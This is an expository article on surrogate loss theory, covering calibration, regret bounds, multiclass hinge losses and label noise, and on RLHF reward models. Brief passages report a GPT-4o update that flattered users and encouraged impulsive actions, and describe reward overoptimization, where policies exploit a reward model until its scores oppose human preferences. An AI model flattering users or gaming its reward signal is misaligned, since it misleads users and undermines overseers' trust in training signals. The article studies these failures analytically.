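# What surrogate loss theory says about when optimizing a proxy recovers the intended objective

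## Surrogate losses, reward models and what a recovery guarantee promises

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and training means adjusting a system until its average loss on example data is small. The loss that designers care about, called the target loss, is often a poor training objective because a computer may be unable to minimize it in reasonable time, or nobody may know how to write it down. Designers then minimize a substitute, called the surrogate loss, and hope that the result also does well on the target loss. Surrogate loss theory is the branch of statistics that works out when that hope is justified, and how well a system is guaranteed to do on the target loss given how well it does on the surrogate.

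In a simple case, a spam filter reads an email x and returns a score f(x), positive for spam and negative for legitimate mail. Users judge the filter by how often the sign is wrong. Engineers cannot easily train on the number of errors, because a small change to the filter usually changes no signs, so the error count doesn't show how to adjust the filter. Minimizing that count directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of filter, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. Engineers instead minimize the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is f(x) if the email is spam and −f(x) if it is legitimate. The margin is positive when the filter is right, and the logistic loss is smooth and falls steadily as the margin grows.

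The two losses can rank filters differently. Suppose filter A gets three emails right, each with a margin of 0.1, while filter B gets two right, each with a margin of 3, and one wrong with a margin of −0.5. A makes no errors and has an average logistic loss of 0.64. B makes one error in three and has an average logistic loss of 0.36. Choosing the filter with the lower surrogate loss would therefore select B, even though it makes more errors.

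The problem is harder for a chatbot, because people want it to be helpful and no formula for helpfulness exists. Developers therefore collect human judgments of its answers and train it to score well on signals built from those judgments. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT after adding one such signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Once released, it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

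### Risk, consistency and regret bounds

For the spam filter, with y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, the target loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Risk is the expected loss over the distribution that emails come from, which for this target is simply the probability of an error:

R(f) = P(sign f(x) ≠ y).

Some emails are spam to one recipient and welcome to another, so even the best possible filter makes mistakes. Write R_min for its risk. Excess risk, also called regret, is what a given filter adds to that:

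R(f) − R_min.

The surrogate has a risk of its own, the expected value of the logistic loss, with its own minimum S_min:

S(f) = E[log(1 + e^(−y f(x)))].

A surrogate is consistent if driving its excess risk to zero also drives the target's excess risk to zero, whatever the data distribution. For any sequence of filters f₁, f₂, and so on:

if S(fₙ) → S_min, then R(fₙ) → R_min.

Filters A and B do not contradict this, because neither is near the minimum. Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 lowers its logistic loss on the three emails to 0.00005, far below B's, and A still makes no errors. Consistency concerns the result of minimizing the loss, and before the minimum is reached, a filter with lower loss may make more errors than one with higher loss.

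That is also its weakness, since real training stops short of the minimum. A regret bound covers the filter that an engineer actually has:

R(f) − R_min ≤ Γ(S(f) − S_min),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. Bartlett and colleagues found the exact condition on a margin-based surrogate under which such a bound says anything useful. The shape of Γ matters in practice. For the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), it is a straight line, while for the logistic loss it grows like a square root, as Mohri and Zhong (2026) recall in *Linear-Core Surrogates*. With a square root, an engineer who cuts the surrogate's excess risk to a hundredth of its former value has cut the guaranteed limit on extra errors only to a tenth.

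A guarantee of this kind compares a system with the best achievable system for the stated target. If the emails contain too little information to tell spam from legitimate mail, R_min is high and a filter can satisfy the bound and still be useless.

### Three sources of error

Bartlett and colleagues separate three reasons why a trained classifier falls short of the best possible one. First, the engineer may have too little data, so the filter fits chance patterns in the sample. Second, the model class H, the set of functions that training can choose from, may be too limited. For example, a filter that adds up one weight per word cannot learn that "free" is suspicious next to "money" but harmless next to "gluten". Third, minimizing the surrogate may lead to the wrong decisions, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model class.

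The effects of data and model class show up as two parts of the surrogate's excess risk. Writing S_H for the lowest surrogate risk that any member of H attains,

S(f) − S_min = [S(f) − S_H] + [S_H − S_min].

More data shrinks the first bracket, but shrinking the second requires a richer class. The function Γ, which depends on the surrogate, then converts the sum into a limit on extra errors. If the second bracket stays at 0.25 and Γ is a square root, the bound is still true but no longer useful, because it permits 50 percentage points of extra error however many emails the engineer collects.

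To study the surrogate alone, Bartlett and colleagues remove the other two sources by using exact expectations instead of samples and letting f be any measurable function. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, objects that this kind of consistency is not relevant to a learner confined to a smaller class H. The member of H with the lowest logistic loss may not be the one with the fewest errors. The alternative is H-consistency, which compares a predictor with the best member of H on both the surrogate and the target. The resulting bounds include an extra term for each loss, which measures how far the best single member of H falls short of what could be achieved by choosing a member separately for each input.

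### From comparisons to a policy

Formally, a chatbot is a policy, which is a distribution π(y | x) over responses y to each prompt x. The designer has in mind a true reward that scores how good each response really is, and wants a policy whose expected true reward is high. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to specify one. Developers therefore usually show people two responses and record which they prefer.

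Turning these choices into scores requires a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which some reward function r determines the probability that response a beats response b:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of 1 point means that a wins 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

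A reward model is a function fitted to such comparisons, usually a language model altered to output a single number. Its training loss on a pair in which a won is −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). If m is the difference in scores, this equals log(1 + e^(−m)), the same logistic loss used to train the spam filter, so much of classification theory applies to the fitting step. But while the filter's score is used to make a yes-or-no decision, the reward model's score becomes the proxy reward, which developers train another system to raise.

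Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which served as the model for many later ones. About 40 contractors took part. Some of their work consisted of writing good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was the reference policy, π_ref. For a set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time (a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons), and the team fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters. In the last step the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the policy's score on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the form that Lambert gives, the core objective is to choose π to maximize

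E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. When β multiplies this penalty, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues instead divide the penalty by β, so in their formulas a larger β lets the policy move further.

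If training could reach any policy whatever, the optimum would be the reference policy with each response reweighted by its score:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from this formula. Under the same formula, small errors in a reward model can greatly change the policy. At β = 0.1, a response that the model overrates by half a point gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight it should have relative to the others. A reward model can therefore fit the comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy, so a guarantee for the whole pipeline has to cover the optimization as well as the fit.

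Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The developer samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As Lambert stresses, this leaves the policy itself unchanged. The distribution of selected responses still differs from the reference policy, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the distance between them as log N − (N − 1)/N. This distance is 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand, so it grows very slowly with N.

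Developers have since added many stages to this recipe, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but they still use learned preference rewards. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used both.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibrated" has two senses in this literature. A surrogate loss is calibrated if minimizing it at each input separately gives the best decision for the target. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) gives an intuitive version, in which nobody can reach the optimal surrogate loss while making a suboptimal prediction. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probability matches how often the event happens. For example, if a spam filter is calibrated, 70 percent of the emails it gives a 70 percent chance of being spam are spam.

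Neither property implies the other. The hinge loss is a calibrated loss, but Bartlett and colleagues show that the score minimizing it is +1 for any email more likely than not to be spam and −1 for any email less likely. An email with a 51 percent chance of being spam and one with a 99 percent chance both get +1, so nobody can recover the probability from the score. Conversely, if 40 percent of all mail is spam, a filter that assigns every email a 40 percent chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster but catches no spam. When Gao and colleagues call their training labels "miscalibrated", they mean it in the forecasting sense. Their labels always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner, which discards information about how close the two scores were.

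### Four assumptions behind the classical guarantees

The guarantees for classification rest on four assumptions. Some are explicit conditions in the theorems, and others are needed to apply the theorems to a system in use.

1. The labels express the target. A spam filter learns the wrong thing if people press the spam button on newsletters they signed up for and have grown tired of. InstructGPT's contractors had not written the prompts they were judging, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author wanted. The team also gave priority to helpfulness in training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the two sets of judgments followed different standards. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats the remainder as noise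 around one shared reward, although some of it may be people wanting different things.

2. The model class is rich enough. For a classifier this means that H contains a function close to the best possible one. Comparisons bring a further requirement, that people really do choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. It can fail however flexible the reward model is: no assignment of scores can reproduce a population in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Misspecification is the general name for a failure of either kind.

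3. The data in use come from the training distribution. Spammers break this assumption whenever they change their wording. A reward model has to extend to new responses, new prompts and new people, as Halpern and colleagues set out. The evidence on new people is fairly reassuring, at least within one pool of contractors. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their contractors and found that the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the contractors they had learned from. New responses are more troublesome, because training changes the policy and the policy produces the responses. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Coverage is the term for how well such data represent what the policy goes on to produce.

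4. The prediction is put to a fixed use, and nobody searches for its highest values. A filter in the classical setting scores whatever email arrives. An optimizer working against a reward model picks responses because they score highly, and so it favors the ones that the model overrates. The model's average error on ordinary responses then reveals little about its error on the chosen ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimizing a policy against a reward model at first produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimization the summaries got worse, and in the end the model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Gao and colleagues measured this decline, known as overoptimization, by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans and treating its score as the true reward. They found it with best-of-N as well as with reinforcement learning,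 which means that picking the top-scoring response can do the damage even when nobody retrains the policy.

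## Classification error replaced by a convex loss

For a spam filter, the target loss counts wrong decisions, and the surrogate is some function φ of the margin m. A simple argument for the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), is that it is at least 1 whenever the filter is wrong, so its average cannot fall below the error rate. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, point out that the resulting guarantee is loose. Suppose every email has a 70 percent chance of being spam. The best possible filter is wrong 30 percent of the time, but no filter can bring its average hinge loss below 0.6. Even after perfect training, the argument guarantees only that the error rate is at most 60 percent.

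Comparing excess risks gives a tighter bound because the unavoidable part of each risk is subtracted. Tong Zhang derived several such inequalities in 2004 for convex losses that meet certain conditions. Bartlett and colleagues then found a single method for every nonnegative margin loss, convex or not. In 2007, Ingo Steinwart extended the approach to problems with more than two classes.

### The surrogate cost of a wrong decision

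Take one email that is spam with probability η, and let α be the score it receives. The margin is α if the email turns out to be spam and −α if it doesn't, so the expected surrogate loss on this email is

C(α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

Bartlett and colleagues compare two minima of this cost. H(η) is the lowest value over all scores. H⁻(η) is the lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, meaning α ≤ 0 when spam is more likely and α ≥ 0 when it is less likely. The loss is calibrated if

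H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η ≠ 1/2.

In other words, the lowest surrogate loss achievable with a wrong decision is always higher than the lowest achievable overall. At η = 1/2 both decisions are equally good, so the definition imposes no condition there.

The boosting algorithm AdaBoost, for example, minimizes the exponential loss e^(−m). Its expected value at score α is ηe^(−α) + (1 − η)e^α. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score, ½ log(η/(1 − η)), and the lowest expected loss, H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). Among scores without the correct sign, zero has the lowest expected loss, which is 1. For an email with a 70 percent chance of being spam, the best score is 0.42 and its expected loss is 0.917, so a wrong decision raises the expected loss by at least 0.083.

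For the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize, the expected loss is a straight line between α = −1 and α = 1 and rises as α moves outside that range. The best score is therefore +1 or −1, and H(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η. For the same email, H is 0.6 and H⁻ is again 1, so a wrong decision adds at least 0.4 to the expected loss.

If an email has a 0.7 probability of being spam, calling it legitimate raises the chance of error from 0.3 to 0.7. In general, a wrong decision raises the chance of error at an input by θ = |2η − 1|, where η is the probability that the input's label is positive. The same decision raises the expected hinge loss above its minimum by at least θ, but it can raise the expected exponential loss by as little as 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is much less than θ when η is close to 1/2.

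### From one email to the error rate

Define ψ(θ) as the gap H⁻ − H at η = (1 + θ)/2. (For some nonconvex losses this gap is not a convex function of θ, and ψ is then the largest convex function that lies below it.) The theorem states that for every measurable function f and every distribution of emails,

ψ(R(f) − R_min) ≤ S(f) − S_min.

If the loss is calibrated, ψ has an inverse on the interval from 0 to 1, and that inverse is the function Γ in a regret bound.

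The proof takes two steps. Let W be 1 on emails where the filter makes the worse decision and 0 elsewhere. Excess error is the average of W·θ, since each wrong decision adds θ. Then

ψ(E[W·θ]) ≤ E[W·ψ(θ)] ≤ E[C(f(x)) − H(η(x))] = S(f) − S_min.

The first inequality follows from ψ(0) = 0 and Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The second holds for each email separately. If the filter decides wrongly, its expected surrogate loss is at least H⁻, so it exceeds H by at least ψ(θ). If the filter decides correctly, W is zero and the expected loss is at least H.

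The bound on excess classification error depends on the surrogate loss. Suppose training reduces the surrogate's excess risk to 0.02. With the hinge loss, the filter's excess error is at most 0.02. With the exponential loss, solving 1 − √(1 − θ²) = 0.02 gives θ ≈ 0.20, so the excess error is at most about 20 percentage points.

Suppose every email has a 60 percent chance of being spam, and a filter gives each one a score just below zero, classifying it as not spam. The filter is wrong 60 percent of the time, when it could be wrong 40 percent of the time. Its exponential loss is about 1 and the minimum is 0.98, so a filter within about 0.02 of the minimum loss can make the wrong decision on every email. Under the hinge loss, the same filter is 0.2 above the minimum of 0.8. Bartlett and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every level of excess error, so no inequality between excess error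 and excess loss that holds for all distributions can improve on ψ.

| Loss | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error when the surrogate's excess is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | θ | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(m) | θ | 0.02 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(1 − m, 0)² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] | 0.20 |

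The last column is only a rough comparison, because doubling a loss doubles its excess risk without changing which filter minimizes it. The shape of ψ near zero doesn't depend on the loss's scale.

The theorem also shows that a margin loss is consistent if and only if it is calibrated. Calibration suffices because ψ is then positive for every θ above zero, so the excess error tends to zero whenever the surrogate excess does. It is necessary because, if a loss is not calibrated, there is some η at which scores with the wrong sign come arbitrarily close to the minimum expected loss. If all the probability is on a single email with that η, training can approach the lowest surrogate risk while always predicting the less likely label.

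### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative, so checking calibration does not require computing H and H⁻.

An email that is more likely than not to be spam shows why this is enough. The slope of C at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative, so a small positive score makes C less than φ(0). For a score of zero or below, C is at least φ(0), because convexity gives C(α) ≥ φ((2η − 1)α) and φ is at least φ(0) at zero and to the left of it. Hence H⁻ = φ(0) and H is strictly lower. The argument also gives a simpler formula for ψ, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), for any convex loss that passes the test.

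The perceptron loss, max(0, −m), fails because its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at m = 0. It comes from the perceptron, an early method for training linear classifiers, and it assigns zero loss to a correct decision and a larger loss to a wrong one the more confident it was. A positive score α has expected loss (1 − η)α, a negative one has expected loss η|α|, and a score of zero has no loss, whatever η is. The function that gives every email a score of zero therefore minimizes the perceptron loss on every distribution. Excluding that function doesn't solve the problem. Dividing all of a filter's scores by 1,000 divides its perceptron loss by 1,000 without changing any decision, so a terrible filter can get arbitrarily close to the minimum.

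The hinge loss is the perceptron loss shifted one unit to the right, so its kink is at m = 1, where it doesn't prevent classification calibration.

Bartlett and colleagues give a less obvious example of a loss that fails. It equals e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones, so it is strictly convex, always decreasing, and above the error count everywhere. But its slope is −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right, which makes the best score exactly zero for every email whose chance of being spam is between one third and two thirds. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the right decision on clear cases but no decision on these doubtful ones. This shows that lying above the error count is not enough to make a loss calibrated. The condition is still necessary up to scale, since Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some multiple of every calibrated loss lies above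 the error count.

### Linear and square-root rates

In the table, the hinge and sigmoid losses have ψ(θ) = θ, while for the other three ψ behaves like θ² near zero, which turns into a square root when the bound is solved for the excess error. A short calculation shows where the square comes from. When η is close to 1/2 and φ is smooth, the cost of a small score in the right direction is approximately

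C(α) ≈ φ(0) − θ|φ′(0)|α + ½φ″(0)α².

The best score is then θ|φ′(0)|/φ″(0), and its loss is lower than that of a zero score by θ²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)). For the logistic loss, which has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero, the reduction is θ²/2. When the two labels are almost equally likely, the best score is close to zero, so having the wrong sign makes little difference to the loss. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, and its best score is one unit from zero even when the labels are almost equally likely.

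*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) generalizes this. It proves that the rate is exactly a square root if φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with nonzero slope and positive curvature at zero. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) had already shown, under somewhat stronger conditions, that the rate could be no better than a square root. They also showed that piecewise-linear convex losses, such as the hinge, achieve a linear rate if they are consistent. The 2024 paper also extends the square-root result to multiclass losses, including the cross-entropy loss that most neural network classifiers minimize.

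The word "universal" in their title needs a qualification. The smooth sigmoid loss and the convex hinge loss both have linear rates, but the sigmoid is not convex and the hinge is not smooth. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) constructed a convex, smooth loss with a linear rate for every target loss with finitely many possible predictions and outcomes. Many researchers had suspected that no loss could combine all three properties. The construction starts from the entropy function that generates a familiar smooth loss and subtracts the lowest achievable target risk from it. The excess risk of the resulting surrogate is the sum of a nonnegative part and a weighted average of the target's excess risks, so the bound is linear.

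With two classes and cross-entropy as the starting point, their construction works out to

φ(m) = log 2 + (1 − m)/2 for margins between −1 and 1,

with curved tails like those of the logistic loss on either side. The pieces join without a kink. Because the middle is straight, the curvature at zero is zero, and the theorem of Mao and colleagues doesn't apply. Here ψ(θ) is at least θ/2, so a surrogate excess of 0.02 limits the excess error to 0.04. And unlike the hinge, this loss keeps the probabilities: when spam is more likely than not, the best score is 1 + log(η/(1 − η)), from which an engineer can recover η. There is a price. With K classes, the multiplier that Cao and colleagues prove for the ordinary rule of picking the highest score grows to K, and each training step has to solve a small extra problem, which takes time proportional to K log K.

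A linear rate does not by itself make a loss the better choice, because the final error rate also depends on how quickly the surrogate's excess risk falls as data accumulate, and curvature can speed that fall. Bartlett and colleagues show that with a sufficiently curved loss and a small, convex model class, the excess over the best member of the class can shrink in proportion to 1/n for n examples, where the standard argument gives only 1/√n. They checked this in simulations with ten input variables, samples of between 10 and 10,000 examples and a family of losses with adjustable curvature. The surrogate's excess risk fell at close to the predicted 1/n for the two more curved losses they plotted, and roughly at the predicted n^(−0.7) for a flatter one. Flatness therefore improves the conversion from surrogate to target but slows learning, and which effect is larger depends partly on how many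 inputs have two nearly equally likely labels.

### Fewer close calls

The 0.20 figure came from an extreme example in which every email was a 60–40 call. Mistakes on clear cases add far more surrogate loss. Under the exponential loss, wrong decisions on all those 60–40 emails produce 20 percentage points of excess error but can add as little as 0.02 to the surrogate loss. The same excess error adds at least 0.2 when it comes from wrong decisions on a fifth of the mail, for which the right answer was certain.

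The guarantee improves when close calls are rare. Suppose every email has one label with at least 80 percent probability, so that θ is never below 0.6. At θ = 0.6, a wrong decision adds at least 0.2 to the expected exponential loss, a third of the 0.6 it adds to the expected error, and this ratio rises with θ. Excess error is therefore at most three times the surrogate's excess, so a surrogate excess of 0.02 now limits excess error to 0.06 instead of 0.20.

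Mammen and Tsybakov proposed a condition in 1999 that covers the cases in between. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, a distribution has noise exponent q if, for some constant c, every classifier satisfies

P(it makes the worse decision) ≤ c · (its excess error)^q.

Every distribution meets this condition with q = 0. With q = 1, the condition means that η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, as in the 80 percent example. For smooth losses with a square-root rate, the excess error is then at most a constant times the surrogate's excess raised to the power 1/(2 − q). Cutting the surrogate's excess to a hundredth cuts this bound to a tenth if q = 0, to about a twentieth if q = 1/2, and to a hundredth if q = 1. The engineer can benefit without knowing q, because the training procedure doesn't depend on it.

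Bartlett and colleagues proved the two-class version, and Ávila Pires and Szepesvári extended it to many classes. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mohri, Mao and Zhong, 2024) derived versions for restricted model classes. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) reached the same exponents from a weaker assumption. Instead of counting every close call in the data, as the original condition does, it counts only those on which a classifier under consideration makes the worse decision. A distribution full of close calls can therefore still satisfy the weaker condition if the available classifiers mostly get them right. Both conditions concern the true probabilities, which nobody observes directly, so in practice the faster rate usually rests on an assumption about the data.

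### Three folders instead of two

Suppose the program sorts mail into three folders, work, personal and promotions, by scoring each folder and picking the highest. Steinwart's version of the theory covers this case. As Ávila Pires and Szepesvári present it, the analyst looks for a positive function δ(ε) such that whenever the expected surrogate loss at an input is within δ(ε) of its minimum, the chance of error there is within ε of its minimum. Averaging over inputs, with a convexity step like the one above, then gives a regret bound. For two classes and a margin loss, finding δ takes a line or two. With more classes, each loss used to need its own derivation, but Ávila Pires and Szepesvári reduced the work for a number of common losses to a two-class calculation.

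Generalizing the hinge loss turns out to be treacherous. Crammer and Singer proposed in 2001 to ask that the correct class beat its strongest rival by at least one unit:

loss = max(0, 1 + highest score among the other classes − score of the correct class).

With two classes, this is the ordinary hinge loss applied to the difference in scores. But suppose an email belongs in work with probability 0.4 and in each of the other two folders with probability 0.3. If all three scores are zero, the loss is 1 whichever folder is correct. If work gets a score of 1 and the others stay at zero, the loss is 0 when work is correct and 2 when it isn't. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so scoring the most likely folder highest gives a larger expected loss than scoring all three equally.

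Smaller leads don't help either. A lead of t, for t between 0 and 1, gives an average loss of 1 + 0.2t, so the loss is lowest when all three folders tie, and the program's tie-breaking rule then determines the folder. This happens because work, although it is the most likely folder, is still wrong more often than right, and a lead raises the loss when it is wrong by as much as it lowers the loss when it is right. When some class has a probability above one half, favouring it does reduce the loss. With two classes, one always has a probability above one half unless they are equally likely, so this failure cannot occur. Mao and colleagues credit the negative result to Zhang in 2004.

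A second variant, due to Weston and Watkins, adds up the shortfalls against all the rivals instead of taking the largest. It works on the email above, where favouring work by one unit gives an expected loss of 1.8, against 2 for a tie. But if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, scores of 1, 1 and 0 give the lowest expected loss, 1.75. These scores rule out the least likely folder but leave the other two tied. As Mohri and Zhong recount, neither variant is consistent.

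Lee, Lin and Wahba found a fix in 2004. Their loss adds up max(0, 1 + score) over the wrong classes and requires all the scores to sum to zero. Each class then contributes (1 − its probability) × max(0, 1 + its score) to the expected loss. The quantities 1 + score must add up to the number of classes, so the expected loss is lowest when the entire total goes to the class with the smallest weight (1 − its probability), which is the most likely class. For probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores 2, −1 and −1 give an expected loss of 1.8, while a tie gives 2. Cross-entropy is calibrated too, since its best scores are the logarithms of the class probabilities, up to a shared constant, and therefore rank the classes by probability.

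### All functions and one distribution

S_min in the theorem is the lowest surrogate risk that any measurable function attains, and the proof relies on choosing the best score for each email separately. A linear filter can't do that, because changing one weight changes the scores of many emails at once. The gap S_H − S_min then stays in the bound, and the restriction can affect the actual error rate too. Long and Servedio showed in 2013 that with a restricted class, minimizing a consistent loss can leave the error rate stuck at a constant while minimizing an inconsistent one brings it close to zero. Mao and colleagues therefore prefer H-consistency bounds, which are specific to the class in use. Cao and colleagues defend the classical setting, arguing that very large neural networks are flexible enough to make it a reasonable idealization.

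The theorem holds for every distribution, but both sides of the inequality must be measured on the same one. Suppose a spam filter is perfect except on one kind of obvious spam, which makes up 2 percent of the mail and gets scores just below zero. The filter's hinge loss and error rate are both 0.02 above their minimums. If spammers notice and send that kind of email until it makes up half of all mail, the excess error rises to 0.5. The theorem still holds because the excess hinge loss also rises to 0.5, but the 0.02 measured on the old mail doesn't bound the error on the new mail.

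## Linear classifiers under label noise and shifted inputs

The guarantee for calibrated losses assumes that a classifier can choose the best score for each input separately. A linear classifier can't do this because it computes each score as a weighted sum of the input's features, using the same weights for every input. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed how badly this limitation can affect boosters, algorithms that build a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules.

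Long and Servedio's theorem covers convex potentials, which are convex margin losses that never increase, have a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and tend to zero as the margin grows. The exponential and logistic losses qualify, but the hinge loss doesn't because its slope is not continuous. Every convex potential is calibrated. Yet for any convex potential, and any rate of random label flips between zero and one half, Long and Servedio construct four examples that some linear rule classifies correctly. The linear rule that minimizes the loss on the noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

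### Four examples with noisy labels

All four examples have two features and a positive label. The "large margin" example is at (1, 0), two identical "penalizers" are at (γ, −γ), and a "puller" is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The sign of the first feature alone is enough to classify all four correctly.

Suppose γ is 0.02 and noise flips 10 percent of the labels. Each example is then positive with probability 0.9, and a score of log 9, or about 2.20, minimizes its expected logistic loss. The linear rule with the lowest average loss has weights of 2.45 and 9.27, which give quite different scores.

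| Example | Features | Best score for this example alone | Score from the best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 2.20 | 0.98 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 2.20 | −0.14 |

The rule would need a weight of 110 on the first feature to give the penalizers a score of 2.20 using that feature alone. The large margin example would then score 110, and each time noise flipped its label the loss would be about 110. Minimizing the average loss therefore keeps the first weight small. It raises the second weight instead, because this lowers the loss on the puller more than it raises the loss on the penalizers, whose scores end up just below zero. The minimum average loss is 0.561, while every linear rule that classifies all four examples correctly has an average loss of at least 0.574.

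This is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Long and Servedio explain that a linear rule has to trade many errors with small losses against a few with large losses, whereas an unrestricted function could make the loss equally small on all the errors by scoring every example at 2.20.

Long and Servedio pick γ after they know the loss and the noise rate, so they prove that bad data sets exist but not how common they are. They also show that stopping the booster early doesn't prevent the failure. Capping the total weight doesn't prevent it either, but they choose the data after the cap is set. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes an experiment on a larger version of the problem, with 21 two-valued features and a simple majority vote as the best rule. LogitBoost, a booster that uses the logistic loss, settled on a worse rule. Mislabeled large-margin examples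 and pullers strongly influenced training, while each penalizer had little influence.

### A richer class or a different loss

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes from using linear classifiers, not from convexity or boosting. They designed a booster that can also train decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, both made the best possible predictions at every noise level they tried. Linear classifiers trained with the same losses fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough.

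Trees resist the noise because they score each group separately. If a fraction p of the clean labels in a group are positive, flipping labels at rate ρ changes the expected fraction to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. This is above one half exactly when p is, so the group keeps the right decision.

However, the four examples are an easy test for a tree. All their clean labels are positive, so a constant score is enough, and a linear rule with an intercept would also succeed. The test is fairer if we add a mirror image of each example, with both features and the label reversed. The best intercept is then zero by symmetry, so the linear rule fails as before, while a tree needs only one split, on whether the first feature is positive. The diagnosis of Mansour and colleagues therefore holds. But they assume that training covers every possible input, which leaves out the main disadvantage of a richer class, that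 it needs more data.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, kept the linear class and changed the loss. Their "unhinged" loss is the hinge loss without the floor at zero, 1 − m for every margin m. If noise flips labels at rate ρ, the expected loss on an example with clean margin m is

(1 − ρ)(1 − m) + ρ(1 + m) = 1 − (1 − 2ρ)m.

Noise makes the line less steep but leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged, so the same rule minimizes the loss with and without it. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, up to scaling and shifting, this loss is the only convex one that ranks all scoring functions the same way with and without noise. The loss has no lower limit, so training needs a cap on the size of the weights. If the cap is on the length of the weight vector, the best weights point in the direction of the average of y·x, the feature vector multiplied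 by its label. For the four examples with γ = 0.02, that average is (0.265, 0.015), and weights in this direction classify all four correctly.

A classifier can be robust to label noise and still be inaccurate. In *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio gave a data set on which the unhinged loss fails even with clean labels. All the labels are again positive. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). With γ = 0.05 the average is about (0.29, 0.20). Used as the weight vector, it gives the last group a negative score, although another linear rule could classify everything correctly. The classifier is therefore wrong on half the data, with or without label noise. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

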